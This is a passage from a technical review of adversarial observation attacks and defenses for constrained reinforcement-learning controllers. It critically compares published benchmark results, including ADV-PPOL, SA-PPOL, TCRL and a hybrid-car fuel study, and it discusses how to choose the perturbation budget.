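The other possibility is that the time-linked attacker had a larger budget. Xu and colleagues write that all attackers are limited to the same ball, but the search in their appendix clips the perturbation to a ball of radius $\bar\epsilon_t$, which keeps growing. Their attacker also selects an action directly, from a set that may include actions no permitted reading could trigger. If the experiments carried out that action without finding a permitted reading that produces it, the attack was stronger than the rules allow.

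TCRL, which comes from the same team as the time-linked attack, keeps the average cost within the limit on all four tasks under that attack. It has no violations under MAD or random noise. Under the MC attack, however, it exceeds the limit on three tasks and has a higher cost than ADV-PPOL(MC) on all four. Each defense does best against the attack its designers built it to resist.

The Ball-Run figures need checking against the original data. Three pairs of mean and standard deviation are identical, to the second decimal, to pairs that Liu and colleagues published for other robots. The undefended clean cost of 4.55 ± 6.58 matches their Drone-Circle entry, TCRL's cost of 1.56 ± 1.41 under the time-linked attack matches an Ant-Run entry, and the 2.73 ± 5.27 for TCRL without its reward constraints matches a Car-Run entry. These matches are very unlikely to be chance. They may be left over from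 a table used as a template. If so, the true Ball-Run costs are unknown, and the better evidence for TCRL's advantage is Ball-Circle, where the time-linked cost falls from 25.3 with ADV-PPOL(MC) to 3.8 with TCRL.

### An attack learned from recordings of safe behavior

Fan and colleagues used the attack least like the one in training. Their attacker can't see the policy's networks or critics, and can't feed the policy readings to see how it responds. It doesn't know the safety rule either, but it has 20 recorded episodes of a controller behaving safely and a simulator of the task and its reward.

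From these, the attacker learns three models. The first is a *constraint score*, an estimate of what the safe controller avoids. The attacker trains its own policy in the simulator to earn reward, then trains the score to be low for states in the recordings and high for states that only its own policy visits. In the speed example, the recordings contain no speeds above 1.5, but a policy trained for reward soon exceeds that speed, so high speeds get a high score. The second model predicts the next observation from the current one and an action. The third is the attacker's own policy, used as a stand-in, or *surrogate*, for the controller under attack.

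At each step the attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \hat c\Big(f\big(o_t,\ \hat\pi(o_t+\delta)\big)\Big),$$

where $o_t$ is the accurate observation, $\hat\pi$ the surrogate, $f$ the prediction model and $\hat c$ the constraint score. The surrogate reacts to the false observation, the model predicts where its action would lead, and the score rates that outcome. After 25 gradient steps the attacker sends the result to the real controller. This works if both controllers react alike. Any competent driver speeds up when the speedometer reads low, so the attacker doesn't need to know which driver it is dealing with.

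The attack was often stronger than attacks with full access. Against undefended policies, it did more damage than random errors in 12 of 15 combinations of task and budget, and in 7 of those 12 it also beat both the MC and MR attacks. It drove the small physical vehicle off the track in 17 of 19 runs, whereas random errors of the same size did not do so in any of 5 runs.

Much of this comes from the constraint score. To test this, Fan and colleagues retrained the score on shuffled labels, so that it no longer separated safe states from others, and let both versions use the real policy's gradients. On Car-Circle, the cost was 101 with the original score, 53 with the shuffled one, and 39 with random errors alone.

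Withholding a controller's own recordings would not stop such an attacker. Recordings of a different policy for the same task worked about as well, with a median cost ratio of 1.03 over 11 pairs of policies. Recordings of undefended policies could also be used to attack defended ones, and these attacks beat random errors in 40 of 54 tests. Adding noise or random episodes to the recordings before release did not reliably weaken the attack. On Car-Circle, the attack's cost was 0.71 to 1.25 times the original, and on Drone-Run the attack sometimes became many times stronger.

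### The 2023 ranking reversed

Fan and colleagues then ran this attack, with a budget of 0.10, on the defended policies that Liu and colleagues had released. The table gives the average cost over 50 episodes of 300 steps each. Fan and colleagues left out one policy because it earned almost no reward.

| Policy | Car-Circle | Drone-Circle | Drone-Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
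| Noise-trained | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| ADV-PPOL(MC) | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| ADV-PPOL(MR) | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| SA-PPOL | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| SA-PPOL(MC) | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| SA-PPOL(MR) | 31.3 | 13.8 | left out |

In the 2023 tests, ADV-PPOL was the safest method and SA-PPOL usually failed. In Fan and colleagues' tests, every version of SA-PPOL beat both versions of ADV-PPOL on every task in the table. They conclude that adversarial training protects inconsistently and that the smoothness penalty lowers the cost a policy incurs under attack.

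The budget explains part of the reversal. ADV-PPOL trained with a budget of 0.05 on the car and 0.025 on the drone, so a budget of 0.10 is twice the training budget for the car and four times that for the drone. A margin sized for one budget is too small for twice that budget, as with the speed controller. Car-Circle looks like such a case. Under random errors of up to 0.10, the policies trained on attacks or noise had costs of only 0.1 to 15, compared with 48 for the undefended policy. Under the directed attack, their costs were 65 to 72, and the advantage of training against MC or MR instead of noise nearly disappeared.

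An undefended policy can also have a margin. On Car-Run, Fan and colleagues attacked FOCOPS policies that drove more slowly than the PPOL car. These policies had zero cost at budgets up to 0.10, even when the attacker could use their gradients. At 0.20 their cost rose to between 29 and 68, still far below the PPOL car's 257. Yet in the 2023 tests, undefended FOCOPS cars had costs of 25 to 27 on this task at a budget of 0.05. Either those cars drove closer to the limit or the newer attack missed weaknesses that MC and MR could find.

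Smoothing reduces the policy's response to any false reading, whatever its source or purpose, and doesn't rely on a fixed margin that a larger attack could exceed. Its benefit should therefore fade gradually as the budget grows, which would favor SA-PPOL in a test well beyond the training budget. But this can't explain a cost as low as 0.8, because SA-PPOL(MC) had already failed on Car-Circle at half this budget.

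In the 2023 test, SA-PPOL(MC) had an average cost of 91.1 there under the MC attack, with a standard deviation of 16.8 across five policies. That spread is small enough that none of the five can have averaged less than about 57. A budget of 0.10 permits every false reading that a budget of 0.05 does, so the worst case at 0.10 is at least as bad. If the released policy is one of those five, the newer attack caused only a small fraction of the damage it could have.

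Fan and colleagues' own results support this. When they replaced the surrogate's gradients with those of the real policy, the cost of SA-PPOL(MC) on Car-Circle rose from 0.8 to 7.5. The policy had therefore looked safer than it was, partly because the surrogate matched it poorly. Their attack also rates only the next observation, whereas the cost critic behind the MC attack estimates all future violations. With a smooth policy, the harm may take many steps to build up.

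The Drone-Run column is also hard to interpret, because the attack on the undefended drone was unusually weak. The drone's cost under that attack was 66. At the same budget, random errors produced a cost of 129, and the same attack with access to the policy's gradients produced 267. The figure of 66 therefore understates how vulnerable the undefended policy is, and the higher costs with adversarial training, 108 and 210, don't show that the defense did harm. The evaluation episodes also lasted 300 steps, although the Drone-Run policies trained on episodes of 100.

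On Drone-Circle, the undefended drone's total cost fell from 54.8 at a budget of 0.05 to 43.2 at 0.10 because it crashed sooner. A defense that kept the drone in the air longer could therefore have a higher total than no defense. The violation rate per step would account for the difference in flight time, but the published comparison of defenses gives only totals.

Finally, the study trained one policy per defense and task. Fifty episodes reliably show how that policy behaves, but not how another training run would turn out. The study gives good reason to doubt that ADV-PPOL protects against larger budgets, but much weaker reason to prefer SA-PPOL(MC), whose main success conflicts with an earlier and more damaging test.

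A comparison at the training budget would be cleaner because only the source of the attack would change. Fan and colleagues attacked the defended policies at 0.05, the car's training budget, but published each defense's costs only at 0.10.

### How a test can make a policy look safe

Several of these disagreements come from attacks that failed because they were flawed, not because the policy was safe. Both kinds of failure produce a low cost, so the cost alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

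The simplest testing mistake is to use attacks with the wrong objective. Jiang, Liu and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, attacked policies that had no adversarial training. Their attack first picks an action that would break the safety rule, then searches for a false reading that makes the policy take it. On a version of Car-Circle with walls, it reached a violation rate of 84.2% at a budget of 0.10 when the attacker knew the policy and how the car moves. MAD reached 9.2%, and two attacks that try to lower reward reached 9.2% and 8.0%, so anyone who had run only those three would have thought the policy fairly safe.

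They attribute the gap to how such policies earn reward. The reward is the lower of two scores, one for progress toward the goal and one for distance from danger. Until the robot reaches its goal, progress is usually the lower score, so an attacker trying to reduce the reward targets progress rather than safety. The attacker's knowledge also accounts for a large part of the difference. Without access to the policy or a model of the car, their own attack's violation rate fell to 16.8%, still nearly twice MAD's.

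A second fault is a search that gets no useful direction, as with the nearly flat cost critic on the physical vehicle. Fan and colleagues count every violating step as a cost, along with every step remaining after the vehicle leaves the track. By this measure, the critic-based attack reached 22.5% of the possible cost, compared with 65.2% for the attack built from recordings, which had no access to the policy. A MAD attack with access to the policy's gradients reached 83.9%.

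The attack built from recordings can fail in a similar way. On Car-Run, safe controllers almost never break the rule, and the attacker could not recover a working constraint score from the recordings of two of the policies. At a budget of 0.10, it caused costs of 4.9 and 0.0. With recordings from another controller, it caused costs of 102.4 and 129.8 against the same policies at the same budget. A tester who ran only the first attack would have reported both policies as safe.

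In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) raise a more general objection to gradient searches, that attacks based on local gradients usually perturb every state alike and ignore how events unfold over time. Their attack for ordinary reinforcement learning concentrates on the states where a false reading matters most, and it outperformed the existing attacks they compared it with. This matters for constrained policies because few states lie just before a boundary, and the readings that bring a robot there may look harmless when the attacker chooses them.

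Early crashes make total cost misleading, because a drone that crashes has fewer steps in which to break the rule. Suppose one drone breaks the rule on half of its steps and crashes after 60, while another breaks it on a fifth of its steps and flies all 300. Their total costs are 30 and 60, so the drone that crashed looks twice as safe. Measuring violations per step corrects this. Another remedy, used in the vehicle experiment, is to count the steps that the robot never drove as violations.

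An evaluation that uses only a few training runs can miss a failure entirely. If one bad run in five explains the high average cost of SA-PPOL(MR) on Car-Run, a test of a single policy would have had a four-in-five chance of finding no violations. Five policies are enough to notice such a failure but too few to estimate how often it happens.

Averaging over attacks is also misleading because an attacker can choose the one that works best. Liu and colleagues report an average for each defense that they describe as covering five attackers, but the figures match an average over six conditions, because they include the run without any attack. The table compares these averages with the highest average cost that any single attack caused in their experiments, including the mixed and minimum-reward attacks.

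| Task | MC-trained: average | MC-trained: worst attack | MR-trained: average | MR-trained: worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Drone-Run | 2.8 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 1.3 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 2.5 | 9.0 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 4.0 | 11.2 | 3.7 | 12.3 |
| Ant-Circle | 2.7 | 9.0 | 1.8 | 5.7 |

All twelve averages are within the limit of 5, but only four of the twelve worst cases are. The worst attack for the MC-trained policies is nearly always MR. For the MR-trained policies, it is MC on Car-Circle and Ant-Circle, MR on Drone-Run and Ant-Run, and MAD on Drone-Circle.

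## How much reward does the protection cost?

On the Run and Circle tasks, a robot that hardly moves has no violations under any attack, so having few violations means little unless the policy still earns reward. The most useful measure is clean reward, which is earned without an attacker, because most episodes have no attacker and a defended policy is cautious in those too.

The table shows how much clean reward each defense gained or lost relative to the undefended PPO-Lagrangian (PPOL) policy, calculated from Liu and colleagues' published averages.

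| Task | Noise-trained | ADV-PPOL(MC) | ADV-PPOL(MR) | SA-PPOL | SA-PPOL(MC) | SA-PPOL(MR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | −1% | −10% | −11% | −5% | −2% | −2% |
| Drone-Run | −1% | −24% | −35% | −2% | −36% | −100% |
| Ant-Run | −1% | −12% | −15% | 0% | −45% | −84% |
| Car-Circle | −4% | −40% | −39% | −2% | −2% | −6% |
| Drone-Circle | +3% | −56% | −49% | −15% | −32% | −52% |
| Ant-Circle | −25% | −35% | −34% | +6% | −100% | −100% |

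ADV-PPOL loses about 30% of its reward on average with either training attacker. The loss is 10% to 15% on Car-Run and Ant-Run, but between a third and more than half on the Circle tasks. Noise training and ordinary SA-PPOL lose the least reward overall of the defenses, but they leave most of the robots vulnerable to the MC and MR attacks.

Liu and colleagues write that ADV-PPOL maintains high rewards in most tasks, but they set a low bar for reward. They counted a policy as failed only if it earned less than 30% of the undefended reward, so an agent could lose two thirds of its reward and still rank among the safest. On Drone-Circle, ADV-PPOL(MC) kept 44% of the undefended reward.

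### Where the reward goes

To withstand a budget of 0.2, the speed controller has to lower its target from 1.4 to 1.3, which makes it 7% slower whenever its readings are accurate.

ADV-PPOL policies have few violations on accurate readings, as would be expected if they keep a margin of this kind. The cost limit is 5, but ADV-PPOL(MC) has a clean cost of zero on five tasks and 1.2 on the sixth, and ADV-PPOL(MR) never exceeds 0.5. On Drone-Circle and Ant-Circle, these costs are far below the undefended policies' costs of about 4.5. The Run tasks are less informative, because the undefended policies also had few violations there.

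Reward that rises under attack is better evidence that the defense lowered it. False low readings push the speed controller from 1.3 back up to 1.5, so the attack restores the speed lost to the defense. The table shows the same test for ADV-PPOL(MR), and its last column gives the share of the lost clean reward that the MR attack restores.

| Task | Clean reward | Reward under MR | Share of loss regained |
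|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 498 | 552 | 86% |
| Drone-Run | 226 | 242 | 14% |
| Ant-Run | 596 | 679 | 77% |
| Car-Circle | 275 | 281 | 4% |
| Drone-Circle | 358 | 364 | 2% |
| Ant-Circle | 123 | 129 | 9% |

Car-Run and Ant-Run behave like the speed controller. On the other four tasks, most of the reward loss remains even when an attacker is trying to raise reward. This may be partly because that attacker is weak. The maximum-action-difference attack happened to raise the Car-Circle reward to 318, though even that recovers only a quarter of the loss.

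The Circle reward is also less forgiving than the Run reward. For a robot at position $(x,y)$ with velocity $(v_x,v_y)$, and a circle of radius $R$, each step earns

$$\frac{x v_y-y v_x}{1+\big|\sqrt{x^2+y^2}-R\big|}$$

plus a term specific to the robot. A car that drives 10% slower on Run loses about 10% of its reward. On Circle, a car that travels one unit inside the circle doubles the denominator and loses more than half. Turning early to stay clear of the strip's edge, or steering less precisely because the position readings may be false, could therefore be expensive. This is a guess from the formula, and training under attack may simply have ended at poor policies on these tasks.

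Even on Car-Run, the loss is larger than the speed example predicts. If reward is proportional to speed and the undefended car drives right at 1.5, then ADV-PPOL(MC) drives at about 1.35, which leaves a margin of 0.15 against an attack budget of 0.05. Under the MC attack its speed rises to about 1.48, so it uses most of that margin. An error of 0.05 changes the speed by exactly 0.05 in the speed example, but it seems to change this car's speed by about 0.13, perhaps because the attacker can shift all of the car's readings together. If training made the car react less to each error, a smaller margin would be enough.

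### Cheaper and more expensive cases

Adversarial training doesn't always reduce reward. On Car-Circle, FOCOPS policies trained against the MR attacker earned a reward of 306 on accurate readings, compared with 304 for undefended ones. Training against MC reduced reward by 12% on the same task. On Car-Run, reward fell by 4% with MR and 7% with MC.

FOCOPS had less reward to lose, however, because its undefended Car-Circle policies earned about a third less than PPOL's 447. But the MR-trained FOCOPS policies still earned 306, more than either version of ADV-PPOL, and were safe under both the MC and MR attacks. Part of ADV-PPOL's loss of reward on this task was therefore avoidable.

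TCRL, which trains on an estimate of worst-case cost, kept more clean reward than ADV-PPOL(MC) on three of the four tasks that Xu and colleagues tested:

| Task | Undefended reward | ADV-PPOL(MC) | TCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 808 | −31% | −17% |
| Ball-Run | 1,132 | −11% | −9% |
| Car-Circle | 175 | −12% | −8% |
| Car-Run | 814 | −6% | −7% |

The largest difference, on Ball-Circle, is uncertain because both defenses have standard deviations above 200. The undefended policy there also had a clean cost of 7.8, over the limit of 5, so it may have earned some of its 808 reward by violating the constraint. On Car-Circle, ADV-PPOL(MC) lost only 12% of the reward, compared with 40% in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The undefended policy earned just 175 here, so there may again have been less reward to lose.

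Xu and colleagues attribute TCRL's higher reward under their time-linked attack to its preference for safer actions in normal conditions, even when those actions earn less reward. That would be the same conservatism as in ADV-PPOL, but TCRL's reward on Car-Run doesn't fit. TCRL earned 900 under attack with almost no violations, while the undefended car earned 882 under the MC attack and had a cost of 282. If reward measures progress along the track, the TCRL car got further and should have been going faster, so it's hard to see how it stayed within the speed limit.

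Smoothness regularization can also greatly reduce reward. In Fan and colleagues' tests, it cut the clean return on Drone-Run from 1,137 to 553. This figure is probably for SA-PPOL(MC), the version that did best against their attack and had already lost 36% of its reward on this task in 2023. Its zero constraint cost under their attack is less impressive because the drone earns only about half the reward.

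### Is the defense only a wider margin?

If adversarial training only makes the robot stay well below the speed limit, an engineer could get the same protection more easily by lowering the limit in ordinary training.

The best evidence for this view comes from the slower FOCOPS cars that Fan and colleagues attacked. Without a defense, these cars were safe at budgets up to 0.10 and failed at 0.20. Their clean returns were 721 to 794, compared with 853 for the PPOL car. If the PPOL car drives at about 1.5 and return is proportional to speed, the FOCOPS cars were driving at roughly 1.27 to 1.40. Their margins would then be 0.10 to 0.23, which is about where they should start to fail according to the speed example.

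Driving more slowly on average clearly wasn't enough to protect Liu and colleagues' own FOCOPS cars. Undefended, they earned 509 on Car-Run, 9% less than PPOL, so they were about as slow as the cars in the later study. Yet the MC attack gave them a cost of 27 at a budget of only 0.05. ADV-PPOL(MC) earned almost the same clean reward, 506, and had practically no violations under that attack. A car that holds a steady speed can earn the same average reward as one that alternates between fast and slow.

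Car-Circle allows a closer comparison because both sets of policies come from the same learning algorithm, FOCOPS. The undefended and MR-trained policies had nearly equal clean rewards and zero clean cost. Under the MR attack, the undefended policies' reward rose from 304 to 383 and their cost went far over the limit. The trained policies' reward rose from 306 to 309, and they stayed safe. False readings changed the trained policies' behavior much less. A wider margin alone would not have this effect, since the speed controller, for example, drifts by the full $\epsilon$ whatever its target is.

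This was one task with five training runs per method, and Liu and colleagues didn't design it to test the margin. A proper control would be an undefended policy trained with a stricter limit, set so that its clean reward matches ADV-PPOL's. If both policies held up equally well under the same attacks, the margin would explain the protection. If the undefended policy failed, adversarial training would be adding something beyond the margin. No published study seems to have run this comparison.

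For Car-Run, the control would have to be trained with a lower speed boundary, for example by counting every step above 1.35 as a violation, and then tested against 1.5. Lowering $\kappa$ from 5 to 0 would hardly change the policy, whose clean cost is already 0.16, because a car moving at 1.49 commits no violations.

On Drone-Circle and Ant-Circle, where the undefended policies use most of their allowance, lowering $\kappa$ might be enough. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that learn from camera images, confirms that tighter limits reduce reward for PPO-Lagrangian, which kept to each limit tested. Those runs had no attacker, so they don't measure how much protection a tighter limit gives.

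### Fuel consumption in a hybrid car

The protection reduced reward much less in an applied study. Yan and Sun (2024), in *Constrained Optimal Fuel Consumption of HEV*, used Liu and colleagues' methods to control a simulated Toyota hybrid on a standard 10.93-kilometer test drive. At each step, the policy reads the battery's charge and the car's speed and sets the engine's power. The reward is minus the grams of fuel burned.

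The charge has to stay inside a band that narrows to a fixed balance point at the start and end of the drive, so the car can't save fuel by arriving with an empty battery. The cost is how far the charge is outside this band, so unlike the robots' costs, it measures how severe a violation is.

These readings can be wrong in practice, because a car estimates its charge from voltage, current and internal resistance, and temperature or faulty sensors can distort the estimate. Yan and Sun add that deliberate attacks could become possible if controllers run in the cloud and receive readings over a network.

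They compared an undefended controller with six robust training methods at a budget of 0.015, using four training seeds for each.

| Method | Clean fuel (g) | Clean cost | Fuel under MR (g) | Cost under MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 334 | 3.8 | 330 | 10.3 |
| Noise-trained | 345 | 1.6 | 352 | 6.0 |
| ADV-PPOL(MC) | 342 | 2.7 | 343 | 6.2 |
| ADV-PPOL(MR) | 341 | 1.6 | 337 | 3.4 |
| SA-PPOL | 324 | 30.1 | 314 | 43.8 |
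| SA-PPOL(MC) | 316 | 23.8 | 308 | 35.3 |
| SA-PPOL(MR) | 1,114 | 201.2 | 1,107 | 203.2 |

Both versions of ADV-PPOL use about 2% more fuel than the undefended controller when the readings are accurate. ADV-PPOL(MR) also cuts the cost under the MR attack by two thirds. The fuel increase may be small partly because the car has to follow the same speed curve under every controller. This fixes most of its fuel consumption, so even a poor controller can't waste a large percentage.

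SA-PPOL and SA-PPOL(MC) use less fuel than the undefended controller, probably by draining the battery, but their costs are six to eight times as high even without an attack. Yan and Sun conclude that every method except SA-PPOL(MR) solves the problem, which seems too favorable to SA-PPOL and SA-PPOL(MC). SA-PPOL(MR)'s fuel consumption has a standard deviation larger than its mean, so at least one of its training runs must have failed badly.

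Noise training did better here than on the robots. It had a lower cost than ADV-PPOL(MC) without an attack and under all five attacks, but used about 1% more fuel. This controller has only two readings, so random errors often come close to the worst combination, which almost never happens with the Ant's 33 body readings.

### Choosing ε from known sensor error

The designer has to choose the perturbation budget before training, and a larger budget usually means a larger loss of reward. For the speed controller, each 0.1 added to the budget lowers the highest safe target by 0.1. Liu and colleagues trained each defense at only one budget per task, so their results don't show how fast the loss grows with the budget for a neural network.

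A budget should also reflect the units of each reading, because an error of 0.05 may be large for a speed and negligible for a distance. A single $\epsilon$ makes sense only after scaling the readings to comparable ranges. The alternative is to set a separate bound for each reading, which changes only the clipping step of the attacker's search.

The best error radius for a defense, meaning the largest observation error it guards against, depends on whether the errors are random or chosen by an attacker. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tests a defense with an adjustable radius. On a small control task, chosen errors of up to 0.075 cut an undefended agent's reward from 200 to 105, while random errors of up to 0.5 cut it only to 145. The best radius was close to the maximum error when the errors were chosen, but smaller than the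 maximum when they were random.

The speed controller shows how much money, or rather speed, this can save. Suppose tests of a speedometer find a constant bias of at most 0.05 and normally distributed random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. A cautious engineer might add the bias to three standard deviations, which gives $\epsilon=0.2$ and a target of 1.3. But random errors partly cancel. With $k=0.5$, they make the car's speed vary with a standard deviation of

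$$0.05\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{2-k}}\approx0.029.$$

The limit allows violations on 5 of 200 steps, or 2.5%, which corresponds to a margin of 1.96 standard deviations, or 0.057. Subtracting this margin and the 0.05 bias gives a highest acceptable target of $1.5-0.05-0.057\approx1.39$. The car loses almost no reward, and nearly half of the remaining margin comes from the bias, which better calibration could remove.

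This calculation fails if an attacker chooses the errors. Sensor data is then of little use for setting the budget, because the attacker doesn't have to stay within the normal range of errors. A more relevant number is the largest error that other checks would miss. If the car compares its speedometer with a second, trustworthy speed sensor and raises an alarm when they differ by more than 0.15, a budget of 0.15 plus the second sensor's own error is reasonable.

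For ordinary sensor error, *conformal prediction* can turn recorded errors into a bound without assuming a normal distribution. Given 99 recorded errors, the 95th smallest is a bound that the next error will respect with a probability of at least 95%, provided it comes from the same source as the others. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) uses a set $E$ of possible errors obtained in this way to tighten a safety rule:

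$$\ell_E(\hat x)=\min_{e\in E}\ \ell(\hat x+e).$$

Here $\hat x$ is the estimated state, and $\ell$ is nonnegative in safe states. For the car, $\ell(v)=1.5-v$. If errors in $\hat v$ stay within 0.1, the tightened rule is $1.4-\hat v\ge0$, so the controller treats 1.4 as its limit. With obstacles, the controller treats each one as larger than it is. Tightening the rule this way would also be a principled way to set the boundary for the missing control experiment.

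An engineer can also start from a finished policy and ask how much sensor error it tolerates. Kraske and colleagues study a version of this question in which an adversary chooses an error that then stays fixed. In their example, a car with a target of 1.3 tolerates a bias of up to 0.2. If the sensor's bias is known to be only 0.05, that policy is slower than it needs to be, at least when nobody is attacking it.

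The designer still has to decide how much reward to give up. Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2022), in *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives*, argue that robustness "may not be desirable at any price" and that designers should be able to explain and quantify how it changes a policy. Their method ranks the objectives by priority to control the loss of reward. This approach suits a task where an attack only wastes time. Where a violation can injure someone, the cost limit has to come first, and the designer can only look for the policy that meets it with the least loss of reward.

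*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits each attack used in training so that the agent can still earn part of the reward. A parameter sets the balance between clean and worst-case performance. The experiments start from an already trained agent on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and measure only reward. Anyone adapting the method to constrained policies would have to check that the milder attacks still expose the violations that matter.
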